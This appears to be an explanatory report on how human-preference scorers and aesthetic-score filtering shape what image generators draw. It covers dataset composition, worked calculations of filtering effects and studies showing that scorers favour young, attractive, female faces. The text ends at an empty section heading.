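What a preference model can learn about subjects depends on the prompts in its training data, what those prompts leave unspecified and how the raters choose. The datasets behind three of the models differ in all of these ways.

| | Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | ImageRewardDB (ImageReward) | HPD v2 (HPSv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the training or annotated set | 37,523 | 8,878 | About 107,500 |
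| Source of prompts | Users of the app | DiffusionDB | DiffusionDB, rewritten by ChatGPT (74%), and photo captions (26%) |
| Who chose | The users themselves | Annotators hired through a data-labelling company | 57 contractors |
| What they had to judge | Which image they personally preferred | Match with the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness | Personal aesthetic appeal, match with the prompt, image quality |

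DiffusionDB is a public collection of 14 million images that Discord users made with Stable Diffusion, and the 1.8 million different prompts they wrote. Asadchy and Schich, in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, searched these prompts for "woman", "female", "girl", "gal" and the equivalent words for men, leaving out any prompt that mentioned both. Of the remaining prompts, 67.8 per cent described women. The prompts about women produced 1,606,013 images (about 11 per cent of the collection), compared with 779,200 (about 6 per cent) for men. The true share for women is probably higher, because the search misses prompts that name an actress or mention a queen.

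Prompts about women and prompts about men also use different adjectives. Asadchy and Schich trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. "Beautiful" and "sexy" were among the words that most strongly indicated a woman, while "masculine" and "bearded" indicated a man.

Fantasy is harder to count. Wu and colleagues found "artstation", the name of a portfolio site for digital artists, in 28.5 per cent of DiffusionDB's prompts, and the name of Greg Rutkowski, a painter of fantasy scenes, in 15.0 per cent. Users add these words to prompts for castles and dragons as well as people, so the figures measure how popular the style is, not how many prompts are for fantasy portraits. One example they give does combine the style with a fantasy portrait, of the goddess Isis as a queen in a "high fantasy" oil painting.

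Many prompts are about women, so the model gets far more practice at ranking pictures of women than pictures of, say, spanners, and it can learn in detail which faces, poses and clothes people choose. These prompts don't teach it to favour women over other subjects, because both images in a comparison are meant to show the subject the prompt specifies. A preference for beautiful faces is correct when the prompt asks for a "beautiful woman", but the model may then apply it to prompts that don't mention beauty.

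ImageReward's prompts are probably less repetitive than DiffusionDB as a whole. Xu and colleagues used an algorithm to select a varied set based on how similar the prompts were, which should reduce near-identical requests for portraits. HPD v2's variety comes partly from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, which supplies 28,172 of the training prompts.

ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts has a less obvious effect on HPD v2. Wu and colleagues wanted to remove contradictory style words, and ChatGPT shortened the Isis prompt to a sentence about a regal picture of the goddess, with no mention of fantasy or oil paint. The rewritten prompt keeps the subject but leaves the style open. Choosing an oil painting over a photograph would have reflected fit to the original prompt, but under the new one it reflects a preference about style, which the model can learn as a style prior. An attempt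 to remove one bias from the prompts could therefore have introduced another into the model.

Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts in Pick-a-Pic may lack details. They recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Wu and colleagues report that 34.9 per cent of the examples use a prompt that appears more than 50 times, though these make up only 4.7 per cent of distinct prompts. PickScore's training corrects for this by giving each example less weight the more often its prompt occurs.

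*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) examined what the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic show. The researchers drew ten random samples of 1,000 examples, kept the image the user had chosen from each example (or a random one if they tied), and ran an object detector on the images they kept. The labels "naked", "breast" and "lingerie" were among those that appeared together with "woman". The researchers traced some of these images to prompts that hadn't asked for nudity, including "An asian woman". The audit also found child sexual abuse material, and Pick-a-Pic's creators took the dataset offline when they learned of this. Their filter had searched the prompts for forbidden words, so it couldn't catch harmful images with harmless prompts.

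This is evidence that sexualised images of women were among the winners, but not that users preferred them, because the audit covered only the chosen images. If both images in a pair showed a naked woman because that is what the generator produced, PickScore learns nothing about nudity from the choice. It can learn a preference only from pairs in which one image is sexualised and the other isn't. Counting how often the sexualised image wins such pairs would show whether users preferred it. The app's design adds some uncertainty, because a user who disliked both images had to pick one, declare a tie or change the prompt to continue.

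The app also replaces only the rejected image, so the preferred image stays on screen and is compared with one new image after another. A single well-liked face can therefore win many comparisons in a row. The weighting by prompt limits the combined influence of these comparisons, but within that prompt the model still learns mostly what distinguishes the winning image from those it beat.

The raters' instructions can strengthen or weaken any preference for particular subjects. Mannering and colleagues found in an experiment that wording affected how strongly people favoured attractive faces. ImageReward's instructions left annotators the least room for personal taste, although they still finished by ranking the images in order of preference. HPD v2's contractors had no special training in art, and checkers compared at least 10 per cent of the contractors' rankings with their own. This should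 catch careless work, but it may also discourage unusual choices.

People disagreed most when the images were of similar quality. The training set of HPD v2 contains images from four generators and some real photographs. On the test set, Wu and colleagues found that two people agreed on only 62 to 66 per cent of comparisons between images from those four generators. Agreement was above 92 per cent when one image came from GLIDE, a weaker generator, and the other from either version of Stable Diffusion. If every pair of images divided people in the same proportion, 65 per cent agreement would mean that about 77 per cent of people preferred one image and 23 per cent preferred the other.

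Only one annotator ranked each group of training images, so with that split nearly a quarter of the recorded choices would go against the majority. The model combines these conflicting choices into one score for everybody. If 60 per cent of people prefer a young face and 40 per cent an old one, the young face scores only 0.41 higher, but a developer who always keeps the highest-scoring image will get the young face every time.

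## How does filtering by aesthetic score change what a generator draws?

Filtering by aesthetic score changes how often each subject and style appears in a generator's training pictures. Subjects that pass the cutoff more often than average become more common, and those that pass less often become rarer or disappear. Anyone who knows the pass rates can calculate this change exactly, but its effect on the pictures the generator draws is harder to establish. When a prompt is vague, the generator should fill in the missing details with whatever its training pictures usually showed. However, it is an inference that the filter causes these defaults, and other causes could produce the same ones.

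### The filtered images in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a useful case because its developers described the training data of each early version. Version 1 is a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, most of which were made by training an earlier one further. CompVis, the research group that trained them, mentions no aesthetic filter for the first checkpoint, v1-1, which it trained on LAION-5B's English-captioned images and then on a high-resolution collection.

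Stable Diffusion v1-2 was the first version trained on images filtered by aesthetic score. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-2 Model Card*, the images for this stage had to score above 5, measure at least 512 by 512 pixels and have an estimated watermark probability below 0.5. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* lists the LAION-Aesthetics 5+ subset as the training data for v1-4, and PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* lists the same subset for v1-5.

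Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained from scratch on a part of LAION-5B filtered to remove explicit content and images with low aesthetic scores, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base* gives the aesthetic cutoff as 4.5.

| Version | Continued from | Aesthetic cutoff | Training steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1 | – | None named | 431,000 |
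| v1-2 | v1-1 | 5 | 515,000 |
| v1-3 | v1-2 | 5 | 195,000 |
| v1-4 | v1-2 | 5 | 225,000 |
| v1-5 | v1-2 | 5 | 595,000 |
| 2.0 | – | 4.5 | 1,400,000 |

v1-4 was trained on aesthetically filtered images for 63 per cent of its training steps, and v1-5 for 72 per cent. The filtered images came last, so training on them could overwrite some of what the model had learned from the unfiltered ones. None of these versions was trained mainly on the 6.5+ subset, which is far too small for that.

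### What a cutoff does to a subject's share

Bayes' rule gives the share of a subject among the images that pass a filter:

*P(subject | pass) = P(subject) × P(pass | subject) / P(pass)*

After filtering, a subject's share of the images is its old share multiplied by its pass rate and divided by the average pass rate. The percentages that Taylor and colleagues report for WikiArt imply that about 2,380 of its 81,444 images score 6.5 or higher, so the average pass rate is 2.9 per cent. Cityscapes have a pass rate of 11.7 per cent, four times the average, so their share quadruples.

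| Genre | Share of WikiArt | Pass rate at 6.5 | Share multiplied by | Share of images at 6.5+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 5.7% | 11.7% | 4.0 | 22.7% |
| Portrait | 17.3% | 4.9% | 1.7 | 29.1% |
| Landscape | 16.4% | 3.8% | 1.3 | 21.2% |
| Illustration | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Nude painting | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Abstract painting | 6.1% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Everything else | 49.8% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 26.4% |

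Filtering increases landscapes' share of the images even though more than 96 per cent of landscapes fail the filter, because other images fail even more often. Most of the increase in cityscapes comes from Cortès and Blanchard, but the shares of portraits and landscapes would grow without them.

These figures overstate the effect on Stable Diffusion's training data, which was filtered at a much lower cutoff of 5. WikiArt as a whole has 7.4 portraits for every illustration, compared with 63 among images scoring above 6.5. At least half of the illustrations would pass a cutoff of 5, so that cutoff could at most double the original ratio, to about 15.

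Filtering can increase a subject's share of the images by at most a factor of 1 divided by the average pass rate, because no subject's pass rate can exceed 100 per cent. The limit for the 2.37 billion English-captioned images in LAION-5B follows from Schuhmann's subset sizes.

| Cutoff | Images that pass | Average pass rate | Largest possible growth | Estimated growth for a subject scoring 0.2 points above average |
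|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% | × 2 | × 1.2 |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% | × 4 | × 1.5 |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% | × 200 | × 2.8 |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% | × 3,800 | × 3.9 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes scores follow a bell curve through the published counts at 5 and 6 (mean 4.65, standard deviation 0.52). It also assumes that the subject's scores have the same spread and that the subject is too rare to affect the average. Real subjects will differ from these estimates.

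Version 1 of Stable Diffusion therefore probably learned from a moderately altered mix of subjects, and version 2.0 from a mix closer to the original. The search engine that Willison built with Andy Baio in 2022 covers only the top 2 per cent of the images that score 5 or higher, so browsing it makes the predictor's influence on Stable Diffusion look larger than it was.

Even a moderate cutoff can remove much more of one culture's art than another's. In the Metropolitan Museum's collection, the median score is 5.73 for European paintings and 4.56 for Islamic art. Version 1's cutoff would keep more than half of the European paintings but fewer than half of the Islamic works, while version 2.0's would keep more than half of both. Taylor and colleagues suggest that filtering may worsen generators' existing difficulty with Persian and Native American art, though they audited the predictor and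 didn't test any generator.

### From training pictures to generated ones

A text-to-image generator learns which pictures go with which captions, so the prompt determines the subject it draws. If the training data contains few hammers, the generator may draw hammers less well, but a prompt for a hammer still won't produce a landscape.

The filter's effect on content appears in what the prompt leaves open. For a given caption, the same rule applies as before, restricted to the pictures that have that caption:

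*new share = old share × pass rate / average pass rate for that caption*

As an invented example, suppose that half of the pictures captioned "a person on a bench" show someone young and half someone old, and that 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second pass the filter. Of every 100 pictures, 15 of young people and 10 of old people remain, so the young people's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. A generator that had learned this distribution perfectly would draw a young person 60 per cent of the time when given that caption. If every caption stated the person's age, the filter would not change the age that the generator draws for a given prompt, but it would still change how many examples of each age the generator had learned from.

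LAION's captions omit many such details, so the generator has to infer them. Sangwu Lee, a researcher at the image-generation company Krea, gave an example in a talk summarised and transcribed in AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026). Krea's captioning model described what a painting showed but repeatedly didn't mention that it was framed and hanging on a white wall. The generator then tended to draw paintings on white walls when users asked only for a painting. Krea removed such images from the training data or used fewer of them.

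That example supports the second half of the chain, in which a detail that is common in the images but rarely mentioned in the captions becomes a default. It involved no aesthetic filter, and Lee gives no count of how often the wall appeared. Still, the same thing should happen when a filter makes a detail common. If the LAION predictor passes more portraits with blurred backgrounds and the captions rarely mention the blur, a generator should learn to blur the backgrounds of portraits by default.

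The way people sample from a generator complicates the prediction. During the later stages of Stable Diffusion's version 1, the developers removed the caption from 10 per cent of the training examples, so that the model also learned to draw without a prompt. This permits classifier-free guidance, in which the program compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. In an idealised account, the chance of drawing picture *x* for prompt *c* is proportional to

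*p(x) × p(c | x)^g*

Here *p(x)* is how common the picture *x* is in the training data, *p(c | x)* is how likely it is to have the caption *c*, and *g* is the strength of the guidance. Suppose men and women are equally common in the training pictures, but 3 per cent of the pictures of men and 2 per cent of the pictures of women have the caption "an engineer". At *g* = 1 there is no exaggeration, and the generator draws a man 60 per cent of the time. At *g* = 5 the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5⁵ to 1, or 7.6 to 1, so it draws a man 88 per cent of the time.

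The LAION predictor scores the image alone, so filtering by its score changes *p(x)* but not *p(c | x)*. If the filter passed the pictures of women twice as often, it would double the odds of a woman at any strength of guidance. At *g* = 5, men would still make up 79 per cent of the engineers. Stronger guidance exaggerates associations between words and pictures without changing the size of the filter's effect on the odds. Real samplers only approximate this formula, but it gives a reason not to attribute every exaggerated stereotype to the filter.

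### Do generators' default subjects come from the filter?

Generators do have strong defaults. Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass analysed more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images for Bloomberg and found racial and gender disparities more extreme than those in the real world, according to MetaFilter's *Humans are Biased, Generative AI is Even Worse* (2023). MetaFilter also mentions a study by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues that found similar effects in Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, before LAION published the August predictor, so that predictor can't explain the disparities in both generators.

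Sexualised images from a generator may come from the unfiltered web rather than from aesthetic filtering. Lensa, a photo-editing app, used Stable Diffusion to make portraits of its users, and Melissa Heikkilä reported in MIT Technology Review that the results sexualised some groups. In a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Bias in AI-generated images* (2023), she attributes this to the LAION-5B training data, because the internet contains so many pictures of naked or barely dressed women and so many racist and sexist stereotypes. Her explanation there doesn't involve aesthetic scores, and filtering by them might have made the problem worse or better. The nudes in WikiArt score low, but their scores are a poor guide to how the predictor scores glamour photographs.

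Measuring the filter's effect requires knowing what the collection contained before filtering. *Unmasking LAION-5B* ran automatic face classifiers over the two main parts of LAION-5B and found that adults aged 20 to 39, white people and males were overrepresented, while middle-aged and older women were underrepresented. A generator that draws young people by default could therefore have learned to do so from the collection even without an aesthetic cutoff.

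Captions that mention women are more common than expected among the LAION predictor's top scores, but the collection being filtered had too many male faces. If women made up 40 per cent of the faces, for example, and their pictures passed the filter 1.3 times as often as men's, their share would rise only to 46 per cent. A filter can therefore favour women and still leave men in the majority, so we can't tell which sex it favoured from the sex that a generator draws most often.

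One partial test would be to give Stable Diffusion v1-1 and v1-2 the same short prompts and count the subjects, backgrounds and styles that each draws. A difference could come from the aesthetic filter, but v1-2 was also trained for 515,000 more steps, on images filtered by size and watermark. The watermark filter alone could change the subjects, since it should remove many stock photographs. Versions 1 and 2.0 are harder still to compare, because a strict classifier removed explicit images from the training data for 2.0. The evidence considered here supports each link separately, but the effect of the aesthetic filter on the finished pictures is still an inference. Measuring it directly would require two generators with the same design and amount of training, one trained on filtered images and the other on a random sample of the same collection.

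In newer systems, a language model that expands the user's prompt can also affect what the generator draws. Lee describes this step as almost essential for a commercial generator, since longer and more detailed prompts tend to produce better images. In AI Engineer's example, "a horse in a field" becomes a request for a photograph with natural daylight and an open landscape, although the user asked for neither a photograph nor daylight. In such a system, a preference for daylight could come entirely from the language model, even if the image generator had learned from a perfectly balanced collection.

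Lee also shows four similar orange skulls that an OpenAI model drew for the prompt "burning skull", and four more varied ones from Krea 2, his company's own generator. He attributes the similarity to developers choosing reliability over variety, and says the safest way to draw a person is to put someone average in the centre of the frame. Four images chosen by a competitor can't show how often the OpenAI model's outputs are this similar, and his explanation covers the whole training process, not just filtering.

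### What developers said about filtering in 2025 and 2026

Krea (2025) reported in *Open Weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, its announcement of 31 July, that the LAION predictor was highly biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. The company said that aesthetic scorers are useful for removing bad images, but that using them to select good ones builds their biases into the generator.

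The claim about women agrees with the caption counts in the audit by Taylor and colleagues, which have the weaknesses already described. The audit has no categories for blur, texture or brightness, so it can't test the other three claims. They are plausible because the predictor was trained on photographs from an online contest. They may also overlap, because portrait photographers often combine a blurred background with soft skin and bright light. A linear predictor that gave high scores to such portraits could seem to have four separate preferences.

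Krea and its partner, Black Forest Labs, both had a commercial reason to stress the problem, since they were promoting a generator with a different look. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents the generator as overcoming the oversaturated "AI look", which it treats as a known issue in image generation. The announcement doesn't trace that look to aesthetic filtering. Training a generator to raise a preference model's score could also produce saturated colours, so the look by itself is weak evidence about the training data.

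In the 2026 *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues at Krea argue that filtering by aesthetic and quality scores introduces biases, for example by treating deliberate motion blur as a defect. They still used the scores to remove extremely poor images as they moved to higher resolutions, but not to show the generator high-scoring images more often.

A lenient filter limits how much any subject's share can grow, but it can still remove a rare style entirely. If a developer removes only the lowest-scoring 2 per cent of images, 98 per cent remain, so no subject's share can grow by more than a factor of about 1.02. But if 1 per cent of the collection looks like an old television screen, and the scorer rates that look as low quality, the filter could remove every such image. Lee gives low-resolution television images as an example of a look that some users want and that a standard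 quality score might reject.

Showing some images more often than others, or oversampling, needs a slightly more general formula. The pass rate becomes the average number of times that the developer shows an image of the subject:

*new share = old share × average showings for the subject / average showings overall*

Suppose portraits make up 20 per cent of a collection, and a developer keeps every image but shows the high-scoring ones three times and the rest once. The portraits' share of showings then depends on how many of them score high. If half of the portraits and a quarter of all images do, portraits are shown twice on average, compared with 1.5 times for all images, and their share rises to 27 per cent.

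Few outsiders can do such calculations for other recent generators. Taylor and colleagues point out that the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, mentions only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". It doesn't specify which filter the developer used, where the cutoff was or how much data was removed. Stability AI released this model's weights, so open weights don't guarantee open information about training data. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers have become more secretive because of lawsuits and other scrutiny. They also note that the LAION predictor has helped to select companies' internal datasets, so its influence extends beyond the public LAION subsets, though its reach among the leading closed generators is unknown.

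### What happens when generators learn from filtered synthetic images?

Training on synthetic images, which are made by another generator, can pass a filter's bias on to a new model. If the first generator was trained on filtered data, its pictures already contain more of the favoured subjects. A developer who scores those pictures and trains on the highest-scoring ones selects for the same subjects again.

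Odds make this easy to calculate. Suppose a generator draws young people in 20 per cent of its pictures, and their pictures pass the filter twice as often as others. The odds of a young person are 1 to 4 before filtering and 2 to 4 afterwards. If the next generator reproduces that mix exactly and its pictures go through an equally selective filter, the odds double again:

*odds after n rounds = original odds × rⁿ*

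Here *r* is the ratio between the two pass rates. If images of young people pass twice as often as other images (*r* = 2), their share rises from 20 per cent to 33, 50 and then 67 per cent over three rounds.

The ratio probably won't stay at 2 if the developer keeps the same cutoff. After the first round, the new generator has learned mainly from pictures that passed, so most of its own pictures should pass too. When nearly everything passes, the two pass rates are almost equal and the selection stops. Selection can continue if the developer instead keeps the top tenth of the pictures each time, because the cutoff then rises with the scores.

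Mixing in real images also slows the process. If a tenth of the training set is synthetic images from the first round, and young people still make up 20 per cent of the rest, their overall share is 21.3 per cent. On this calculation, a small amount of synthetic data should do little harm.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that even a small proportion of AI-generated images biased Krea's generator. They attribute this to synthetic images tending to be easier to learn. If so, the generator would learn more from each synthetic image than from each real one, and the simple average would underestimate the effect. They used purpose-built classifiers to exclude synthetic images from the first and largest stage of training. This is a developer's account of its own experience, and it concerns AI-generated images in general, not just those filtered by score.

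In his talk Lee called synthetic data "sticky", and said he could recognise models that had learned heavily from the outputs of OpenAI's or Google's image generators. If he is right, a developer can inherit another company's preferred subjects and styles without running an aesthetic predictor. Some developers may do this by accident when they collect images from the web, because people who generate several pictures usually post the ones they like.

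## Do preference models reward attractive faces, or only better pictures of faces?

PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS tend to score more attractive faces higher, and picture quality probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Most of the evidence comes from Mannering and colleagues, who tested people, scorers and generators in turn. Their results on edited faces need the most caution, because Xu (2026) found in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* that effects measured on synthetic faces can shrink, vanish or reverse on real ones.

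Mannering and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator from 2022, for "a photo of an attractive face". They then blurred the picture and had OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, restore it as an unattractive face. The older generator's picture has misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and overly smooth skin, while the newer one's has no obvious flaws. PickScore still gave the flawed picture of an attractive face 20.52 and the cleaner picture of an unattractive face 20.03. ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and MPS also scored the flawed picture higher. The formula for preference models converts PickScore's lead of 0.49 into a prediction that 62 per cent of people would choose the flawed picture, which may well be accurate.

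### Do people rank attractive faces higher?

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people through Prolific, an online panel, and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

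The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, so that flaws in the generated faces couldn't affect it. For each participant, the researchers calculated how much more attractive the higher-ranked photograph was, on average, than the lower-ranked one. The higher-ranked photograph tended to be more attractive under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference), and the effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028).

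Faces that looked more trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence for this was weaker. The photographs show celebrities, but familiarity made no significant difference. The attractiveness effect was smaller among participants who took longer over the survey, but this could have been chance.

Asking about fidelity reduced the effect but didn't remove it, possibly because attractive faces look more real. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment by Makowski and colleagues, who showed people real faces and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. The more attractive a face was, the more often people called it real.

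Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so someone who had just ranked a face first may have rated it higher to be consistent. Ratings from a separate group would remove this problem.

To show how large the effect could be in practice, the researchers simulated a leaderboard. LMArena, a website where users vote between two generators' pictures, turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. The simulation had two teams, each starting at 1500 points. One consisted of less attractive real faces (mean rating 34.1) and the other of more attractive AI-generated faces (67.9). Over 10,000 runs based on the participants' rankings, the AI-generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average. The Elo formula converts that into a share of wins:

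*1 / (1 + 10^(−124/400)) = 0.67*

When the researchers instead paired more attractive real faces (63.5) with less attractive AI-generated ones (53.7), the real faces led by only 12 points, but the attractiveness gap was also much smaller, at 9.8 points instead of 33.8. A straight line through the two results would put the AI-generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. The researchers assume that the photographs are better pictures. Two results can't establish a line, but these give no sign that participants saw them that way.

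The simulation uses pairs chosen to differ in attractiveness, and Mannering and colleagues present it as illustrating a possible vulnerability, not as measuring any existing leaderboard. A real leaderboard also includes many prompts without faces, which would weaken the effect.

### How do scorers respond when a face becomes more attractive?

To test the scorers, the researchers edited 100 CelebA-HQ photographs with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that encodes a picture as numbers and can redraw it after those numbers are changed. CelebA-HQ labels faces for 40 attributes, such as "young", "chubby" and "attractive". For each attribute, the researchers made four versions of every photograph, with random edit strengths from −0.5 to 0.5, which gave 16,000 images. They then scored the images against the caption "a photo of a face" and measured the correlation between edit strength and score.

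| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Other strong correlations, positive | Other strong correlations, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Oval face 0.49, bushy eyebrows 0.48, rosy cheeks 0.41 | Chubby −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55, arched eyebrows 0.52, lipstick 0.51 | – |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face 0.47, bushy eyebrows 0.38, young 0.37 | Chubby −0.45 |
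| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose 0.49, arched eyebrows 0.32 | Chubby −0.46, double chin −0.35 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Bushy eyebrows 0.32 | Narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34, mouth slightly open −0.27 |
| LAION predictor | Not in its top five | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35, earrings 0.34, arched eyebrows 0.32 | Moustache −0.31 |
| CLIP | Not in its top five | Bushy eyebrows 0.33, male 0.28 | Heavy makeup −0.33, lipstick −0.31, necklace −0.27 |

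Attractiveness has the highest correlation for every preference model except ImageReward. Mannering and colleagues included CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls because neither learned from people's choices between images. They conclude that the pattern comes from training on such choices. Adding lipstick tends to lower CLIP's score for "a photo of a face" but to raise the score from PickScore, which began as a CLIP model. This fits their conclusion, though the comparison isn't exact because CLIP comes in several versions.

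The instructions for ImageReward's annotators also stressed fidelity, so its lower figure is consistent with the smaller effect among participants who ranked by fidelity. But ImageReward also differs in architecture and training prompts, so the wording of the instructions is only one possible cause.

The ranking of attributes is less certain than it appears in the table, because the same edit strength may not change every attribute by the same amount. If the "attractive" edit alters more of the face than the "pointy nose" edit, it will tend to have a higher correlation even if people care equally about both.

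Attractiveness also overlaps with age, gender and expression. In *An Adult Developmental Approach to Perceived Facial Attractiveness and Distinctiveness*, an analysis of 134,942 ratings, older faces scored 17.0 points lower for attractiveness than young ones. Women's faces scored 5.4 points higher than men's, and happy faces 6.0 points higher than neutral ones. An edit that makes a face more attractive will therefore probably make it look younger and more feminine too. PickScore's correlation with youth is 0.56, not far below its correlation with attractiveness.

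A different caption might remove the effect, so the researchers tried four kinds: an empty one, the constant one, a template that named the edited attribute, and a description of each image by Gemma 4, a language model. The individual descriptions usually lowered the correlation with attractiveness, and eliminated it for ImageReward but not for PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 or MPS. This would be expected if part of the preference is a bonus that applies whatever the prompt.

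### Why does the LAION predictor look different?

The LAION predictor's result and the audit by Taylor and colleagues come from different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Mannering and colleagues compared each face with altered versions of itself. The audit compared captions across the whole web collection, which also includes pictures of sofas, logos and car parts, and found that captions with "woman" or "women" were overrepresented among images scoring at least 6.5.

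A scorer can favour portraits of women without favouring more attractive faces. Suppose it gives a typical web image 4.7 and a typical portrait of a woman 5.4, but its score changes by less than 0.05 when the portrait is edited to make the woman more or less attractive. Portraits of women would then pass a cutoff far more often than the average image, but the editing test would show almost no effect of attractiveness.

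The two results may also conflict less than they seem. Mannering and colleagues see no pattern in the attributes that raise the LAION predictor's score, but blond hair, earrings, arched eyebrows and the absence of a moustache are all more typical of women in celebrity photographs, so the predictor may have a mild preference for feminine faces. The test also doesn't rule out an effect of attractiveness. Attractiveness was not among the predictor's five strongest correlations, but the fifth was 0.31 in size, so the correlation with attractiveness could be anything up to that size. ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness was 0.30.

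The predictor was trained mostly on contest photographs from AVA, which offer a further explanation. *The Beauty of Capturing Faces* (Redi, Rasiwasia and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,141 AVA portraits, using software to estimate each sitter's age, gender and race. These traits had very low correlations with the contest scores. The sharpness of facial features mattered more. The sharpness of the right eye alone predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.40 for all 300 measurements combined.

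Redi and colleagues didn't measure how attractive the sitters were. But age and attractiveness are closely related, so if the voters had strongly favoured attractive faces, young sitters should have scored noticeably higher. However, contests with themes such as "Portrait Of The Elderly", where every entry showed an old person, would hide a general preference for youth.

### Does the effect appear in real photographs?

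An editing network may draw attractive faces better than unattractive ones, perhaps because its training data contained more of them. Mannering and colleagues therefore also tested unedited photographs. They used only HPSv3 for this test because, they said, the other preference models had been trained only on AI-generated images. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in CelebA-HQ, and also in SCUT-FBP5500, a set of faces that people had rated for beauty from 1 to 5.

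For CelebA-HQ, the researchers also used LASSO regression to find which of the 40 attributes best predicted HPSv3's score. LASSO penalises every attribute's weight, and the less useful attributes drop out as the penalty rises. "Attractive" remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next two, "wearing hat" and "oval face", dropped out at 0.25. "Young" and "heavy makeup" weren't among the last five. This suggests that youth and makeup add little to the prediction once attractiveness is in the model, which the editing experiment couldn't show.

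Real photographs still vary in picture quality. An attractive celebrity may sit for better photographers, and good light can make anyone look more attractive. *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* describes an experiment in which people sorted 40 photographs of two strangers by identity. They made a median of 7.5 piles because photographs of the same person differed so much. A beauty rating based on one photograph therefore reflects both the face and the particular photograph.

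Realism may also affect such ratings. According to *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, some studies have found that people judge more realistic faces more favourably, and its own participants rated AI-generated faces as more attractive than real ones. Better picture quality could make a face seem more attractive.

A simple calculation shows how strong this link would have to be. If attractiveness had no effect of its own on HPSv3, and went with higher scores only because attractive people appear in better pictures, then

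*r(attractiveness, score) = r(attractiveness, quality) × r(quality, score)*

The correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's scores is 0.35. If picture quality had a correlation of 0.7 with those scores, it would need a correlation of 0.5 with attractiveness to explain the whole 0.35. That is possible for celebrity photographs, but the same explanation would have to hold in two separately collected datasets. Quality probably explains some of the 0.35, but it would have to be strongly linked to attractiveness to explain all of it.

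### What happens to faces when a generator follows the scores?

Mannering and colleagues also tested whether raising a scorer's output makes generated faces more attractive. They used the labels from the two photograph collections to train a network to estimate attractiveness from 0 to 1. Its estimates matched CelebA's yes-or-no label 81 per cent of the time.

Stable Diffusion v1.5 was fine-tuned to raise its HPSv2.1 score, and a smaller generator of celebrity faces to raise its PickScore. In both cases, the average estimated attractiveness of the faces rose over three rounds of training, and they became younger and more often female. Fine-tuning for PickScore also turned many non-white faces white.

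A more direct test used ReNO, which optimises a generator's initial noise, to increase the HPSv2.1 reward for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". PixArt-α, an open generator, followed the prompt well at first, with an average estimated attractiveness of 0.15 across 5,000 images. After 20 optimisation steps, the average was 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, another open generator, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

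This is better evidence of a subject prior than the tests with a neutral caption. A better picture of an unattractive face would have satisfied both the prompt and a preference for quality. Instead, PixArt-α's average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 while its faces matched the prompt less closely. In a smaller test with 100 images for each of three prompts, almost all the finished faces looked very attractive, whether the prompt specified an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face.

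Some of the increase may still come from picture quality. The network that estimates attractiveness was trained on photographs and may rate faces in optimised images as more attractive because their skin is smooth. Optimisation might also change faces regardless of the reward. Abdel Magid and colleagues checked for this in their own experiments with a reward that measures fine detail and uses no trained scorer. Running the "unattractive" prompt with that reward would show how much of the increase is due to HPSv2.1.

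The three-prompt test also changed the apparent sex of 64 faces, 61 from male to female and 3 from female to male, according to an automatic classifier. Other scorers can have the opposite effect. When Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised images with ImageReward, more than 39 per cent of the female faces became male, according to their classifier. They also found that optimisation can sexualise the people shown.

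These effects could reach many users. Mannering and colleagues looked up all 18 open-weight generators on LMArena's text-to-image leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had been trained with some form of preference alignment, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear. Developers may use their own preference data, so some of the ten may not have learned from the scorers in the study.

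### What Xu's audit adds

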